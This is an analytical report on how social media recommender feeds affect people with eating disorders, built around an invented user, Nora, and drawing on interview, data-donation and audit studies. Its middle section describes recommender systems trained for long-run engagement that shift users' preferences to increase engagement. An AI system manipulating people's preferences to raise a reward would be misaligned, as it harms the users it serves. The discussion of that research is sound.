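Labels also can't show how much of something a person sees. Participants said that unrealistic bodies came to look normal with repeated exposure. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first diet video of the day does Nora 0.1 units of harm, and each further one that day does 0.1 more than the one before. Watching one video a day for ten days does her 1 unit of harm in total. Watching the same ten videos, with the same labels, in one evening does 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5 units.

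Some benefits also come from the combination of posts in a feed rather than from any single post. For example, one of Kim and colleagues' participants put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content.

To tell the two sources of harm apart, researchers would have to record what surrounds each item and how often similar items appear, then check whether spacing similar items out reduces the harm. Counting alone would be misleading, because someone training for a marathon may want fifty running videos a week, while a single one might set Nora back.

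### Can they change course?

A feed may serve someone well today but be hard to escape when their goals change. Kanwal and Tran argue that when it is unclear what a person wants, a system should keep that person's options open rather than commit heavily to its best guess. A feed that fills up with diet content after one bad evening does the opposite. Similarly, one of Kim and colleagues' participants said that after liking a single conspiracy post, they got many more that they didn't want.

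The people in that study who were most satisfied with their feeds also felt most in control of them. But people can feel in control when they aren't, so how the feed changes after a request is better evidence of control. If Nora asks for no more diet videos, an auditor could count how many appear among the next 200 items, then repeat the count a month later.

Users can also resist recommendations by watching less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who limit how far recommendations shift their opinions by consuming fewer of them. The model assumes that opinions drift back to a baseline when the influence weakens. For Nora, though, using the app less would also mean seeing less from the recovery accounts she follows.

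Controls have drawbacks even when they work. Milano and colleagues note that a filter can reveal private information, because asking to exclude a topic suggests that the person finds it distressing or unacceptable. And before Nora's treatment, a feed that followed her instructions exactly would have shown her as many diet videos as she wanted.

### Did the feed produce the goal?

Feeds change what people want, as parents, friends and advertisements do. The particular worry about recommender systems is that those rewarded for engagement can get more of it by changing people's preferences than by satisfying their existing ones. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. This may be because more content suits them, or because they are strong and so produce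 more engagement than weak ones. People whose choices are predictable are also easier to keep engaged.

Suppose Nora has varied interests and finishes half of the videos she sees, or 50 out of 100. Showing her 20 videos that she likes less, and finishes only 40% of the time, would narrow her interests to diet content, and she would then finish 80% of the videos she sees. Over 100 videos, she would finish 20 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.8 = 72. A system trained to maximise this total would show her the first 20 videos if it learned the pattern, whereas one trained to maximise the chance that she finishes the next video would not favour them, because she finishes them less often than her usual videos.

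Recommender systems can change people's preferences without anyone intending it. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that as platforms optimise for long-term engagement, strategies that exploit changes in preference are "bound to arise". Systems that optimise only for the short term can also change preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes a loop in which a feed influences what people watch, what they watch changes what they like, and the feed then responds to their new tastes.

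Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users because researchers can't directly observe real people's true preferences. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and started everyone near the same point. Users chose less randomly at two other points, so a system could increase engagement by shifting their tastes there. One recommender learned to maximise the next response and another to maximise engagement over the whole run. A third also aimed at the long run, but its training gave equal weight to how well its recommendations suited users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed from a random feed.

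| What the recommender maximised | Score by preferences at the time | Score by starting preferences | Score by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three scores over the long run | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system did best by the usual standard, shown in the first column. Its users liked its recommendations because it had changed their preferences. Judged by their original preferences, the recommendations had slightly negative value. The third system lost some engagement but did far better on the other two scores.

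Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewarded manipulation, so their experiment shows that manipulation can happen and that a designer could detect it, but not that any platform does it. They also showed that a model trained on past choices could predict shifts in preferences well enough to rank the systems correctly before anyone used them. They did this in a simulation where they knew roughly how preferences turned into choices. No one knows this with much confidence for real people, and the preferences in the model are closer to momentary inclinations than to considered goals.

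*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a real platform, involving a temporary campaign meant to do social good. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended, which wasn't the purpose. This shows that a short burst of behaviour can change what a feed shows for much longer. It doesn't show that people's goals changed, but the same mechanism could turn one bad week of Nora's into months of diet videos.

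Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on how much a system may change people. Let D be the distance, at a given moment, between what someone is expected to want under the feed and what they would have wanted under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The limit has two parts:

D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T ≤ B, and each D ≤ δ

B caps the total change over the period and δ caps the change at any one moment. The baseline is hard to choose. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparison with no intervention works poorly when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. If Nora would have become steadily more ill without the feed, a feed that helped her want recovery would change her a great deal and might exceed the limits, while one that did nothing about her illness would comply.

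The origin of a goal can't by itself settle whether the goal is a person's own. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that externalist theories struggle to separate influences that destroy autonomy from the ordinary causes of behaviour without being arbitrary, and that it would be naive to imagine a self free of outside influence. Someone who takes up pottery because TikTok kept showing it to her has a goal that the feed produced, but she is probably better off for it. A goal is more suspect if it appeared only after weeks of similar videos, fades during a month away from the app, and embarrasses the person once she learns how she came by it.

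### Five cases

Here are the six questions applied to five invented people. Nora, now in treatment, watches a recovery video. A beginner who wants to get fitter follows a gym routine. A woman with relatives in a war zone watches news from there. A nurse watches trivial videos for the evening after a hard shift. A person with anorexia, who says her goal is to lose weight, watches weight-loss videos.

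| Question | Recovery video | Gym routine | War news | Trivial videos | Weight-loss videos, anorexia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Yes, to recover | Yes, to get fitter | Yes, to know what is happening | Yes, to rest | Yes, by her own account |
| Hindsight | Glad, even if it upset her | Glad | Glad, though distressed | Glad after one evening, less so after ten | Glad now, perhaps not after treatment |
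| Health | Better if it helps her to eat with others | Better, unless exercise becomes compulsive | Lower mood, but she copes | No change, unless she loses sleep | Worse |
| Repetition | One badly made video could hurt | Many could make appearance seem all-important | Hours a day could overwhelm her | Any harm comes from quantity | Both one video and many can hurt |
| Control | She can mute a creator who upsets her | He can switch to other sports | She can stop the updates at night | She can stop when she wants to | The feed gives her more when she asks |
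| Origin | Her goal came first | The feed may have suggested it | Her family is the reason | Tiredness is the reason | Her illness probably is, though the feed may strengthen it |

On these assumptions, both the war news and the trivial videos serve the person watching. Judging by mood alone would make the news look bad and the videos good, and judging by seriousness would do the reverse. Small changes to either example could change the conclusion. If the woman watched the news until three every morning, she would have a reason to watch less of it, though not to stop. If the nurse had meant to watch for twenty minutes and was still watching at midnight, she would be closer to the impulsive viewer of the two-selves model.

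Whether a gym routine video helps or harms depends most on who is watching. One professional interviewed by Shrestha and colleagues said that fitness influencers help some people become healthier but can harm people who are obsessed with exercise. A beginner and a compulsive exerciser might click the same buttons and give the same reasons for watching, and differ mainly in how they are doing a few months later.

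### When the goal may be a symptom

The fifth person could be Nora a year before she sought treatment. She is already dangerously thin and wants to be thinner. She is glad to have seen the videos, the feed shows her more when she asks, and she had the goal before she installed the app. Only the harm to her health counts clearly against the videos.

A colleague whose doctor has advised him to lose weight might answer every question about his goals and his feed just as Nora does, and similar videos might do him good. A standard based only on what people say would therefore have to treat them alike.

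Calling Nora's goal pathological would distinguish them, but the argument is circular if the only evidence is that she has anorexia. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* cites this criticism of some assessments of patients' capacity to refuse treatment, which presume incapacity from the diagnosis without engaging with the patient's own reasoning. Most doctors don't seem to presume this. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, surveyed physicians who treat eating disorders, and 23% in Japan, 32% in the UK and 35% in the US said that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions.

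*Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry* suggests looking at a longer stretch of the person's life. A patient may be fully committed to avoiding weight gain when she enters hospital, even at the risk of dying, and no longer fully endorse that aim after a period of treatment. A reason to give her later view more weight, whether or not we agree with it, is that malnutrition affects decision-making (Yan, Yeo and colleagues, 2026, *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*) and she is better nourished when she looks back. A critic could object that treatment changed her, so the later view is no more authentically hers than the earlier one. Her better nutrition is a reply to this objection, but the same reply is weaker for someone who has regained weight and still wants to lose it.

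A feed has to choose videos now, before anybody knows what Nora will think after treatment, but her present views may include more than the wish to be thin. *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* describes Amy, a hypothetical patient whose words come from real interviews. She didn't want treatment, but she also heard a "little voice deep down inside" telling her that she did. *‘Terminal anorexia’*, written from lived experience, argues that the clinical label "ego-syntonic" (in harmony with the self) is an oversimplification, and doubts that anyone can be in harmony with such a distressing illness.

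So it is worth asking Nora about more than her weight, because she may also want to concentrate at work, see her friends, or get through a meal without panic. Kanwal and Tran's idea of inner coherence helps here, since it concerns how far the layers of a person's preferences favour incompatible actions. If losing weight prevents most of the other things she wants, a feed that promotes it undermines her goals by her own standards, and we can say so without calling her values pathological.

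That won't work for everyone. Someone might say sincerely, month after month, that being thin matters more to her than work, friends or health. Her considered goal and her health conflict, and the six questions don't settle which should take priority, so someone has to judge how much each matters. The case for not recommending weight-loss videos to her seems strong, because anorexia can kill and she would lose little, since she could still search for the videos and follow the people who make them. Blocking her searches would restrict her more and so need a stronger justification, and doing it without telling her would need a stronger one still.

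### Is this paternalism?

Even that mild conclusion lets someone else's view of Nora's good override what she says she wants. A much harsher case debated in medicine is treating young people with anorexia against their will, which can involve physical restraint. Yan and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on the subject. The arguments in favour included saving the patient's life, her impaired capacity to decide, and the gratitude that some patients express later. Those against included her distress, the violation of her autonomy, and damage to her relationships with her parents and clinicians. Only three of the papers were empirical, so we can't tell from the review how many patients end up grateful.

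The best argument for coercion applies to emergencies in which only force will save a life, and these almost never arise in recommending content. But leaving a video out of a feed is far milder than holding someone down, so much weaker reasons could justify it.

Defenders of intervention often reply that a platform can't avoid choosing, since something has to come first in the feed. Kanwal and Tran similarly write that systems that structure interaction are "never neutral". This is true, but it doesn't justify hiding content from someone on the suspicion that it is bad for them, just as having to put the sweets somewhere doesn't entitle a shopkeeper to hide them from a customer he suspects has diabetes.

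Bonicalzi and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between descriptive autonomy, the abilities that make someone self-governing, and normative autonomy, the right to be treated as a person who makes her own choices. A person can lack full descriptive autonomy in a particular decision and still keep her normative autonomy. So even if illness is driving Nora's request for weight-loss videos, she is still entitled to know that the platform has refused it and to argue back. Limits she had set for herself while well would raise the fewest problems, but she hadn't set any before her treatment.

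### What if her answers keep changing?

Most of these questions involve asking people what they want, and the answers are less reliable than they seem. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when they are told its survival rate than when they are told its death rate, although the two carry the same information. Their preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Hunger changes how people weigh risks and delays, which matters a good deal for someone who is undernourished.

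Asking people whether their feed serves their goals can change their answer. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said the interview had made them realise that their feed wasn't always something they cared about or agreed with. A single interview isn't enough to tell whether the participant had really reflected on their feed or was politely agreeing with what the interviewer seemed to think.

Stated preferences are still useful. What people watch is at least as sensitive to mood and setting, so a platform that ignored what they said would only be relying on another unstable signal. It can ask on different days and in different words, and give more weight to answers that recur. If Nora says in March, in June and after an argument with her mother that she wants fewer diet videos, her answer is unlikely to be caused by the wording of the question. If her answers keep changing, the platform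 has a reason to keep her feed varied and easy to change until they settle.

### Whose idea of wellbeing?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Some say it is pleasure, others getting what one wants, and others a list of goods such as health, knowledge and friendship. Milano and colleagues raise this problem for a proposal to build recommenders that promote a deeply satisfying life. They write that "millennia of reflection" have not settled what a good human life is.

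For most feeds, the disagreement between theories of wellbeing makes little difference. Losing sleep, friends and the ability to eat a meal is bad on nearly any view. The theories differ on the nurse's trivial videos, which someone who equates wellbeing with pleasure would approve of and someone who equates it with achievement might not. It seems reasonable to let her decide. The theories also differ on the person who wants thinness above everything. If wellbeing is simply getting what one wants, the weight-loss videos may be good for that person. A defender of that view can say that only informed desires count, but the person may already know the risks.

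Stray and colleagues doubt that platforms can limit themselves to not making people ill and avoid deciding what a good life is, because a recommender has to select something, and a rule against harmful items doesn't determine which of the others to show. Under Kanwal and Tran's framework, the system would aim at its best estimate of what is good for the person, and separate limits would rule out some ways of pursuing it. Nora's own answers could guide the ranking, with a limit on how far her health may decline. Someone would still have to decide how large a decline is too large, but that question is narrower than what a good life is, and her doctors could help answer it.

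## How do feeds lead people with eating disorders to harmful content?

Pro-eating-disorder content encourages or normalises disordered eating. It first spread through websites and forums whose members treated anorexia as a way of life, and people generally had to go looking for it. In 2022, the British charity Beat surveyed 255 people with experience of eating disorders. One respondent quoted in Beat's *Online Safety and Eating Disorders* recalled that having to search had made it easier to stop, but said that social media suggestions now made such content unavoidable.

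### From a pause to a full feed

*'Falling down the rabbit hole'* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 17 young women in the UK, aged 18 to 25, who had experienced an eating disorder or disordered eating. Several described watching one unhelpful video that happened to come up, then being shown more like it and struggling to get rid of them. The researchers call this "View One, See More".

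The women paused on videos for different reasons. One said "morbid curiosity" made her seek out content she knew would make her feel worse. Another would open a creator's profile to look for pictures from when that person was more ill. Even a good recovery video can lead someone to harmful content. A third woman compared herself with people who were recovering well and felt that she wasn't working hard enough, but part of her didn't want to be like them, and she ended up looking at accounts she called awful.

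Anorexia may also affect attention directly. Parnell and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Neimeijer, Roefs and de Jong, which found that pictures of food capture the attention of people with anorexia more strongly. They might therefore spend longer on food videos, though the interviews weren't designed to test this.

The system then treats the pause as interest. Michigan State University's *Ask the expert* (2026) warns that hovering over a video for a few seconds is enough. Pressing "not interested" may not cancel the effect. One of the women used the button, but she was always tempted to look at the creator's account, and hated herself for it. Parnell and colleagues suggest that her visits to the accounts may have counted as interest and undone what the button did.

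After that, the feed shows more of the same. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) produced this effect deliberately. They built software that interacts with TikTok videos, for example by liking them, and in eight experiments it drove the feed towards topics and sentiments they had chosen.

*Not Just Algorithms* (2024), by the policy group Reset.Tech Australia, used test accounts, which investigators run to see what a system recommends to a certain kind of user. The group opened one account each on TikTok, Instagram and X for an imaginary 16-year-old, liked 50 pro-eating-disorder posts on each, and classified the next 355 recommendations. Pro-eating-disorder content made up 67% of recommendations on X, 23% on Instagram and none on TikTok. On Instagram, it appeared only after the group had left the account unused for a week.

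The TikTok result seems hard to reconcile with the interviews. One account may not be typical, and the watchdog group Media Matters described the opposite experience in *TikTok propelled our account into a pro-eating disorder void* (2025). Reset.Tech also counted only content it classed as pro-eating-disorder. The women complained mostly about food diaries, before-and-after pictures showing weight gain, and gym videos from accounts that presented themselves as supporting recovery. A feed could contain plenty of these and still score low on Reset.Tech's count.

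Getting away from harmful content is difficult because a single lapse can look like renewed interest. Suppose Nora scrolls past diet videos nine times out of ten. If ten appear in an evening, and her chance of skipping each one is independent of the others, her chance of skipping all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On roughly two evenings out of three, the system will record at least one apparent sign of interest.

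Knowing how the system works doesn't seem to help much. One woman said she understood the algorithm and still got "sucked into" the content. Another said she needed to mute and block things while she was in a healthy state of mind. Parnell and colleagues infer that such tools may work least well for people who are most ill. Some of Beat's respondents avoided or deleted apps instead, and one found that this built their confidence.

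These are people's own accounts. Parnell and colleagues interviewed 30 people and analysed the 17 who talked about TikTok's effect on their mental health, so the study can't show how common the experience is. The researchers also didn't compare the women's beliefs about the algorithm with records of what they had watched.

### Algorithmic linkage

One of the women thought she had liked someone's recovery video and then started getting videos about disordered eating, which she couldn't stop. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic linkage" for a connection between two kinds of content that differ in theme but engage the same user. Recovery content and pro-eating-disorder content have opposite aims, but both are about having an eating disorder. If the same people watch both, a system that learns from users' attention will group the two together.

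Suppose a platform has a million users, of whom 10,000 finish a certain recovery video and 20,000 (2%) finish a certain pro-eating-disorder video. If the two audiences were unrelated, about 200 people would finish both. Suppose 3,000 do. Then 30% of the people who finish the recovery video also finish the harmful one, which makes them 15 times as likely to finish it as the average user. A system that had learned this pattern would tend to recommend the harmful video to people who had finished the recovery video. The calculation uses no information about what either video encourages people to do.

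The most direct evidence that feeds lead people from recovery content to harmful content comes from Pinterest, where people browse and save images. According to Griffiths and colleagues, *Recommender System-Induced Eating Disorder Relapse* (Golbeck, 2025) combined content analysis with queries to the platform and found that after users viewed recovery posts, Pinterest recommended material that reinforces eating disorders. Because the recovery posts came first, this is better evidence of a path from one to the other than people's memories are. The result may not apply to TikTok, which uses different signals and a different kind of feed.

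*The complexities and contradictions of online eating disorder content*, which brings together 13 qualitative studies, describes similar confusion on Instagram, where users in recovery complained that the algorithms treated diet content and body positivity as the same thing. *Enhancing contact recommendation in social platforms through mental health awareness* points out that recommendations of accounts to follow can also expose people at risk to harmful content.

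### Recovery content on TikTok

Griffiths and colleagues first examined the recovery content. On one day in June 2025, they collected the top 25 posts under each of ten popular recovery tags, without logging in, to limit personalisation. Of the 250 posts, 58.4% contained recovery-oriented themes. In some of these, people challenged their guilt about eating or explained that nobody can tell who has an eating disorder by looking.

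Half of the posts contained elements that reinforce eating disorders, such as romantic portrayals of starvation or a focus on measuring bodies and food. Mixed messages appeared in 27.6% of posts. One creator, for example, promoted an app as part of her recovery story.

A post could fall into more than one of these groups. Of the 250 posts, 146 had recovery-oriented themes and 125 had disorder-reinforcing ones, so at least 21 had both. The exact figures depend on judgement, because one researcher led the coding and she used a method that treats themes as interpretations. But the overall finding fits earlier work. *Visions of recovery* (Greene, Norling and colleagues, 2023), which Griffiths and colleagues cite, found diet culture in 44.4% of 241 recovery posts.

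The second part of the study looked at real feeds through data donation, in which users download their platform records and give them to researchers. The 42 participants, aged 16 to 38, all reported a current eating disorder diagnosis, and about three-quarters had anorexia. Software used tags, including misspellings meant to get past moderation, to sort the videos TikTok had delivered to them over a month.

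On average, each participant received 5,871 videos, including 139 with recovery tags and 39 with pro-eating-disorder tags. Half of the participants received 13 or fewer pro-eating-disorder videos, but such videos made up a fifth of one person's feed.

People who received more of one kind of video also received more of the other. Griffiths and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which equals 1 when ranking people by either kind gives the same order, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.91 for the number of videos and 0.77 for their share of each feed. The correlation for the number of videos was still 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for how many videos each person received overall, so heavy use of TikTok doesn't explain the link. Videos with both kinds of tag, about a quarter of those the researchers identified, don't explain it either, because the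 main analysis left them out.

### Does one kind lead to the other?

Even a correlation of 0.91 doesn't show that recovery videos lead to harmful ones, because a person's interest in eating disorders could independently increase both. For example, a system could handle the two topics separately and give each person 30 recovery videos and 10 pro-eating-disorder videos for every unit of interest. Someone with one unit would get 30 and 10, and someone with five would get 150 and 50. The correlation across users would be 1, even though watching a recovery video never led to a harmful one. Adjusting for total use of TikTok wouldn't reveal this, because two people can watch the same number of videos and have very different interests.

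The order could also be the reverse, with someone watching pro-eating-disorder videos for weeks and then receiving recovery content because the system links the two. Griffiths and colleagues compared totals for the month and didn't examine which kind came first. They say their results can't support conclusions about how TikTok's algorithm causes the pattern, and they suggest experiments with test accounts. If accounts used only to watch recovery videos later received more harmful videos than accounts used only to watch gardening videos, that would be much stronger evidence that watching recovery content leads to harmful content.

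If recovery videos lead the feed to recommend harmful ones, Nora has to weigh the support she gets from the recovery videos against that harm. But if the harmful videos appear because of her own attention to diet videos, giving up the recovery accounts would take away that support without removing the harmful videos.

Griffiths and colleagues also found no link between how much recovery content people received and how severe their symptoms were. This is weak evidence that such content makes no difference. With 42 participants, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.41, but only a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.30 and a 9% chance of detecting one of 0.10. Recovery videos might help some people and make others worse, so even a larger study might find little overall association. Still, the finding makes a strong effect in either direction less likely.

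### Finding support in the same feed

According to Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, Paula Saukko and colleagues interviewed 31 UK adults with current or past eating disorders about TikTok, Instagram and similar platforms. Participants had looked for recovery and wellbeing content but kept getting weight-loss videos and beauty posts. Saukko adds in *New research suggests how social media draws vulnerable users back* that some moved between supportive and harmful material within minutes. Several said this constant switching made it harder to stop thinking about weight. Some believed it had contributed to setbacks in their recovery, but Saukko stresses that the interviews can't establish cause.

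Many of the same people said that social media had helped them. It gave them reassurance, practical advice, and a way to hear about experiences that were hard to find offline. Some saved messages or images to look at in difficult moments. In Beat's survey, 91% of respondents had encountered content that was harmful in the context of their eating disorder, yet 77% felt that online spaces could be positive. One respondent wrote that seeing how good life could be after an eating disorder had comforted them when nobody around them seemed to relate.

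Participants in Saukko's study also managed their feeds by blocking triggering content, unfollowing accounts, reporting inappropriate advertisements and seeking out posts about mental health. The researchers call these "DIY" practices. People may manage their feeds differently as they recover. *My eating disorder story*, a study of people who share their recovery publicly, found that many left social media early on and later returned with clearer purposes, such as finding reliable health information. Some eventually moved away from eating-disorder content altogether because they no longer wanted the illness to define them.

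Following recovery accounts is common advice, but Griffiths and colleagues expect it to fail unless people also block harmful accounts and shape their feeds in other ways. In an interview with Michigan Public (2025), University of Toronto researcher Amanda Raffoul pointed to research suggesting that body-positive content may not counteract content that promotes weight loss or unrealistic standards of beauty.

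Saukko reports in *Importance of digital media designs for mental health* that recovery influencers were helpful but sometimes repeated the kind of body images that triggered people. Private messaging with close friends and family also helped, and it doesn't depend on a recommender system. The summary draws on interviews with 31 people recruited in 2020. If they are the same people as in the later publication, their accounts predate several years of changes to the apps.

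### Advertising as a second route

Nora's feed also contains advertisements, which are selected differently. Advertisers choose the kinds of people they want to reach, and platforms typically hold an automatic auction for each advertising space. An advertisement's score in the auction depends on how much the advertiser will pay and how likely the user is to respond.

Suppose a diet app offers £2 per click and a bookshop offers £1, and the system estimates a 3% chance that Nora will click on the diet app's advertisement and a 2% chance that she will click on the bookshop's. The expected payment is 6p from the diet app and 2p from the bookshop, so Nora sees the diet app's advertisement. She would see it even if she were equally likely to click on both, because the diet app pays more per click.

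Following different accounts may do little about this. One of Beat's respondents wrote, "I control what I follow but have no control about ads". 76% of respondents thought online advertising was harmful for people with eating disorders. Some reported that looking up recovery or body positivity had brought them advertisements for weight loss. Several of Saukko's interviewees also felt "bombarded" by diet and fitness advertisements after engaging with material about eating disorders. A system that links recovery to weight loss could produce this pattern without any advertiser intending to reach people who are ill.

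Advertisers could also deliberately reach people with eating disorders. Reset.Tech examined the targeting tools that platforms offered in 2024 and found that advertisers on TikTok and Meta's platforms could target people who had interacted with pro-eating-disorder content. On X, they could target followers of pro-eating-disorder accounts and people who resembled those followers. Google allowed targeting by search terms and by the YouTube channels people watched. The findings don't show how many advertisers used the tools this way.

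Checks on the advertisements themselves were also weak. Reset.Tech submitted 12 fake advertisements promoting dangerous ways to lose weight. TikTok approved all of them, Facebook 83% and Google 75%. The group withdrew them before they could run.

Much of the advertising that troubles people is legal and ordinary. Equip, a company that treats eating disorders, found in its survey *New Research* that nearly 80% of respondents had seen advertisements or influencer posts about weight loss, dieting, fitness or changing one's body. Of those, 28% said it had made them more anxious about their weight or appearance. Dozens mentioned advertisements for weight-loss drugs unprompted. Equip has a commercial interest in the subject, and the survey's category includes a lot of harmless fitness content, but the results fit what people told Beat.

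Pinterest banned weight-loss advertisements in 2021. The ban covered only advertisements, according to The Lily's *Pinterest just banned weight loss ads for those struggling with eating disorders*. Ordinary users could still post the same messages for free.

### Why rules on removal miss so much

Platforms have rules against content that promotes eating disorders, but they often fail to enforce them. When Reset.Tech reported explicitly pro-eating-disorder posts, TikTok removed 15.5% of 110, Instagram 6.3% of 175 and X 6% of 100. Greene and colleagues note that such content has remained easy to find on TikTok partly because people misspell tags to avoid moderation.

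Even if platforms enforced their rules perfectly, most of the content Parnell's interviewees complained about would remain. Food diaries, gym routines and before-and-after pictures are usually borderline content, and moderators who judge videos one at a time can't catch harm that comes from repetition. *Impact Ambivalence* (2023) also found a gap in research on food content and disordered eating, despite a large body of work on other kinds of digital content.

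Recovery posts are especially hard to moderate because harmful details often appear within a supportive story. Beat's *Eating disorders and social media* warns that it can be hard to recognise which content is dangerous. A creator may show how ill she was to explain how far she has come, and a viewer may take the picture as something to match. People with lived experience told Shrestha and colleagues that social media encourages competition over who can be thinnest, and even who can recover fastest.

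A rule broad enough to remove all of this content would also remove much of what helps people. If TikTok had deleted every post in Griffiths's sample with a disorder-reinforcing element, it would have removed at least 21 that also had recovery-oriented themes. Some mixed posts could reduce shame or make viewers feel less alone, though they might also put people off treatment.

Griffiths and colleagues propose a stricter standard for recovery spaces than for the rest of the platform. They argue that people who look up recovery content are probably seeking help, so body comparisons and detailed food measurements are riskier there than elsewhere. They also want recommender systems to stop mixing recovery and pro-eating-disorder content in the same feed. A platform could then leave a frank but upsetting video on its creator's page, where followers could find it, without recommending it to Nora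 because she had watched another video to the end.

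## How much harmful content do vulnerable users receive, and what does it do to them?

People often make three claims at once: feeds show more harmful content to vulnerable users (those whom such content is especially likely to harm), the recommender system is responsible, and seeing the content leaves these users worse off. Any one of these could be true without the other two. Nora might get fifty diet videos a week because she searches for them, or get them without searching and feel no different. Or she might see only one and find it harder to eat dinner because of it. Studies that test one of these claims well are usually weak on the others.

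### Do people with eating disorders see more?

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared the TikTok feeds of 42 people with eating disorders, 76% of whom had anorexia, with those of 49 healthy people. The feeds contained 1.03 million videos, delivered over a month. The researchers looked for videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and for what they called "toxic" eating disorder videos, which resemble pro-eating-disorder content. They then modelled how likely TikTok was to deliver each kind of video to people in each group, and how likely those people were to like it.

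TikTok delivered disproportionately more of all four kinds of content to people with eating disorders than to people without them. The difference in likes was much smaller. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), a later review of the research, reports that people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos but much more likely to receive them. Heavier use doesn't explain the difference in what they received, because the two groups used TikTok about equally.

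A million videos is a less impressive sample than it sounds, since they came from only 91 feeds and the videos in one person's feed resemble each other. Statisticians often adjust for this with a formula:

Effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of videos, m is the number per person (about 11,300) and ρ measures how alike one person's videos are, from 0 to 1. If ρ were 0.05, the million videos would carry about as much information as 1,800 unrelated ones. The researchers used multilevel models, which allow for this clustering. But the result still depends on 42 people being typical of those with eating disorders, and people who agree to hand over their records may not be typical.

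It also matters whether a difference is reported in relative or absolute terms. If toxic videos made up 0.02% of the feeds of healthy people and 0.6% of the feeds of people with eating disorders, the second group's share would be 2,900% higher, but more than 99% of its videos would still not be toxic. If dieting videos made up 1% of the first group's feeds and 4% of the second's, the share would be only 300% higher, but the difference would amount to about five times as many extra videos.

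In the data-donation study of recovery content described earlier, videos with pro-eating-disorder tags made up about 0.7% of what participants received, or slightly more than one a day on average. The true figure is probably higher, because the software recognised videos only by their tags. But half of the participants received no more than a third of the average, and one received far more than was typical. Most people with eating disorders may therefore see little explicitly harmful content, while a few see a great deal.

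### Meta's study of teenagers

Meta has studied a broader category of content on Instagram. Reuters revealed the research in October 2025 in *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens*, which the Deccan Chronicle carried in full. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then looked through samples of what those teenagers had seen over three months.

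They looked for "eating disorder adjacent" posts, which prominently displayed certain body parts, contained explicit judgements about body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram's rules allowed these posts, so most would count as borderline content.

| What teenagers saw | 223 who often felt bad about their bodies | The other 926 |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder adjacent posts | 10.5% | 3.3% |
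| Wider sensitive content, such as risky behaviour and suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

In every 200 posts, teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw about 21 that were eating disorder adjacent, and the others saw about 7. The first group made up 19% of the teenagers and, if everyone looked at the same number of posts, would have received 43% of this material. More than half would still have gone to the others, which complicates any plan to protect only those at risk.

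Meta's existing screening tools, designed to catch posts that broke its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content. The researchers weren't surprised, because the company had only recently begun building software to detect such content.

Meta's researchers wrote that they couldn't establish what caused what, and that teenagers who already felt bad might be seeking the posts out. They also grouped teenagers by how they said they felt *after using Instagram*, so the first group may include people who felt fine until the posts upset them. The comparison therefore can't show that Instagram sends more of this content to people who were vulnerable beforehand.

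Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics professor at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust and said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles psychologically vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The figures are compatible with that, but would look much the same if the teenagers had found the posts themselves. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers saw on Instagram.

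### Is the recommender system responsible?

The content of a feed depends on both the software and the person using it. A system could send people with eating disorders more diet videos than it would send other users who behaved the same way. It could also respond to their behaviour exactly as it responds to everyone else's, with worse results for them. Any system that treats a pause on a video as interest could do this.

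Likes record only a small part of what people do, so the 2024 study's finding on likes does not establish that the participants' behaviour had little to do with what they received. In their review, Griffiths and colleagues list other signals that TikTok uses, including viewing time, replays, pauses, swipe speed, searches and visits to a creator's profile. Someone who watches a diet video out of fear has no reason to press "like" but may still watch all of it.

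Suppose Nora and a friend each receive 100 diet videos in a month and like two. Nora finishes 70 and her friend finishes 20. A researcher who counted likes would find no difference between the two users, while a system that counted completed views would rate Nora's interest three and a half times as high. If her feed filled with diet videos the following month, the researcher might wrongly conclude that nothing she did had led to it.

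Griffiths and colleagues think that passive signals such as viewing time create a self-reinforcing loop. This seems likely, and it fits the interviews in which people said that one pause led to many similar videos. But the absence of likes can't confirm it. A person who searched for diet videos every night and never liked one would have the same pattern of likes as a person who couldn't look away when such videos came up. Researchers can estimate viewing time from the gaps between videos if a donated record shows when each one started. A list of searches would also help to tell these two people apart.

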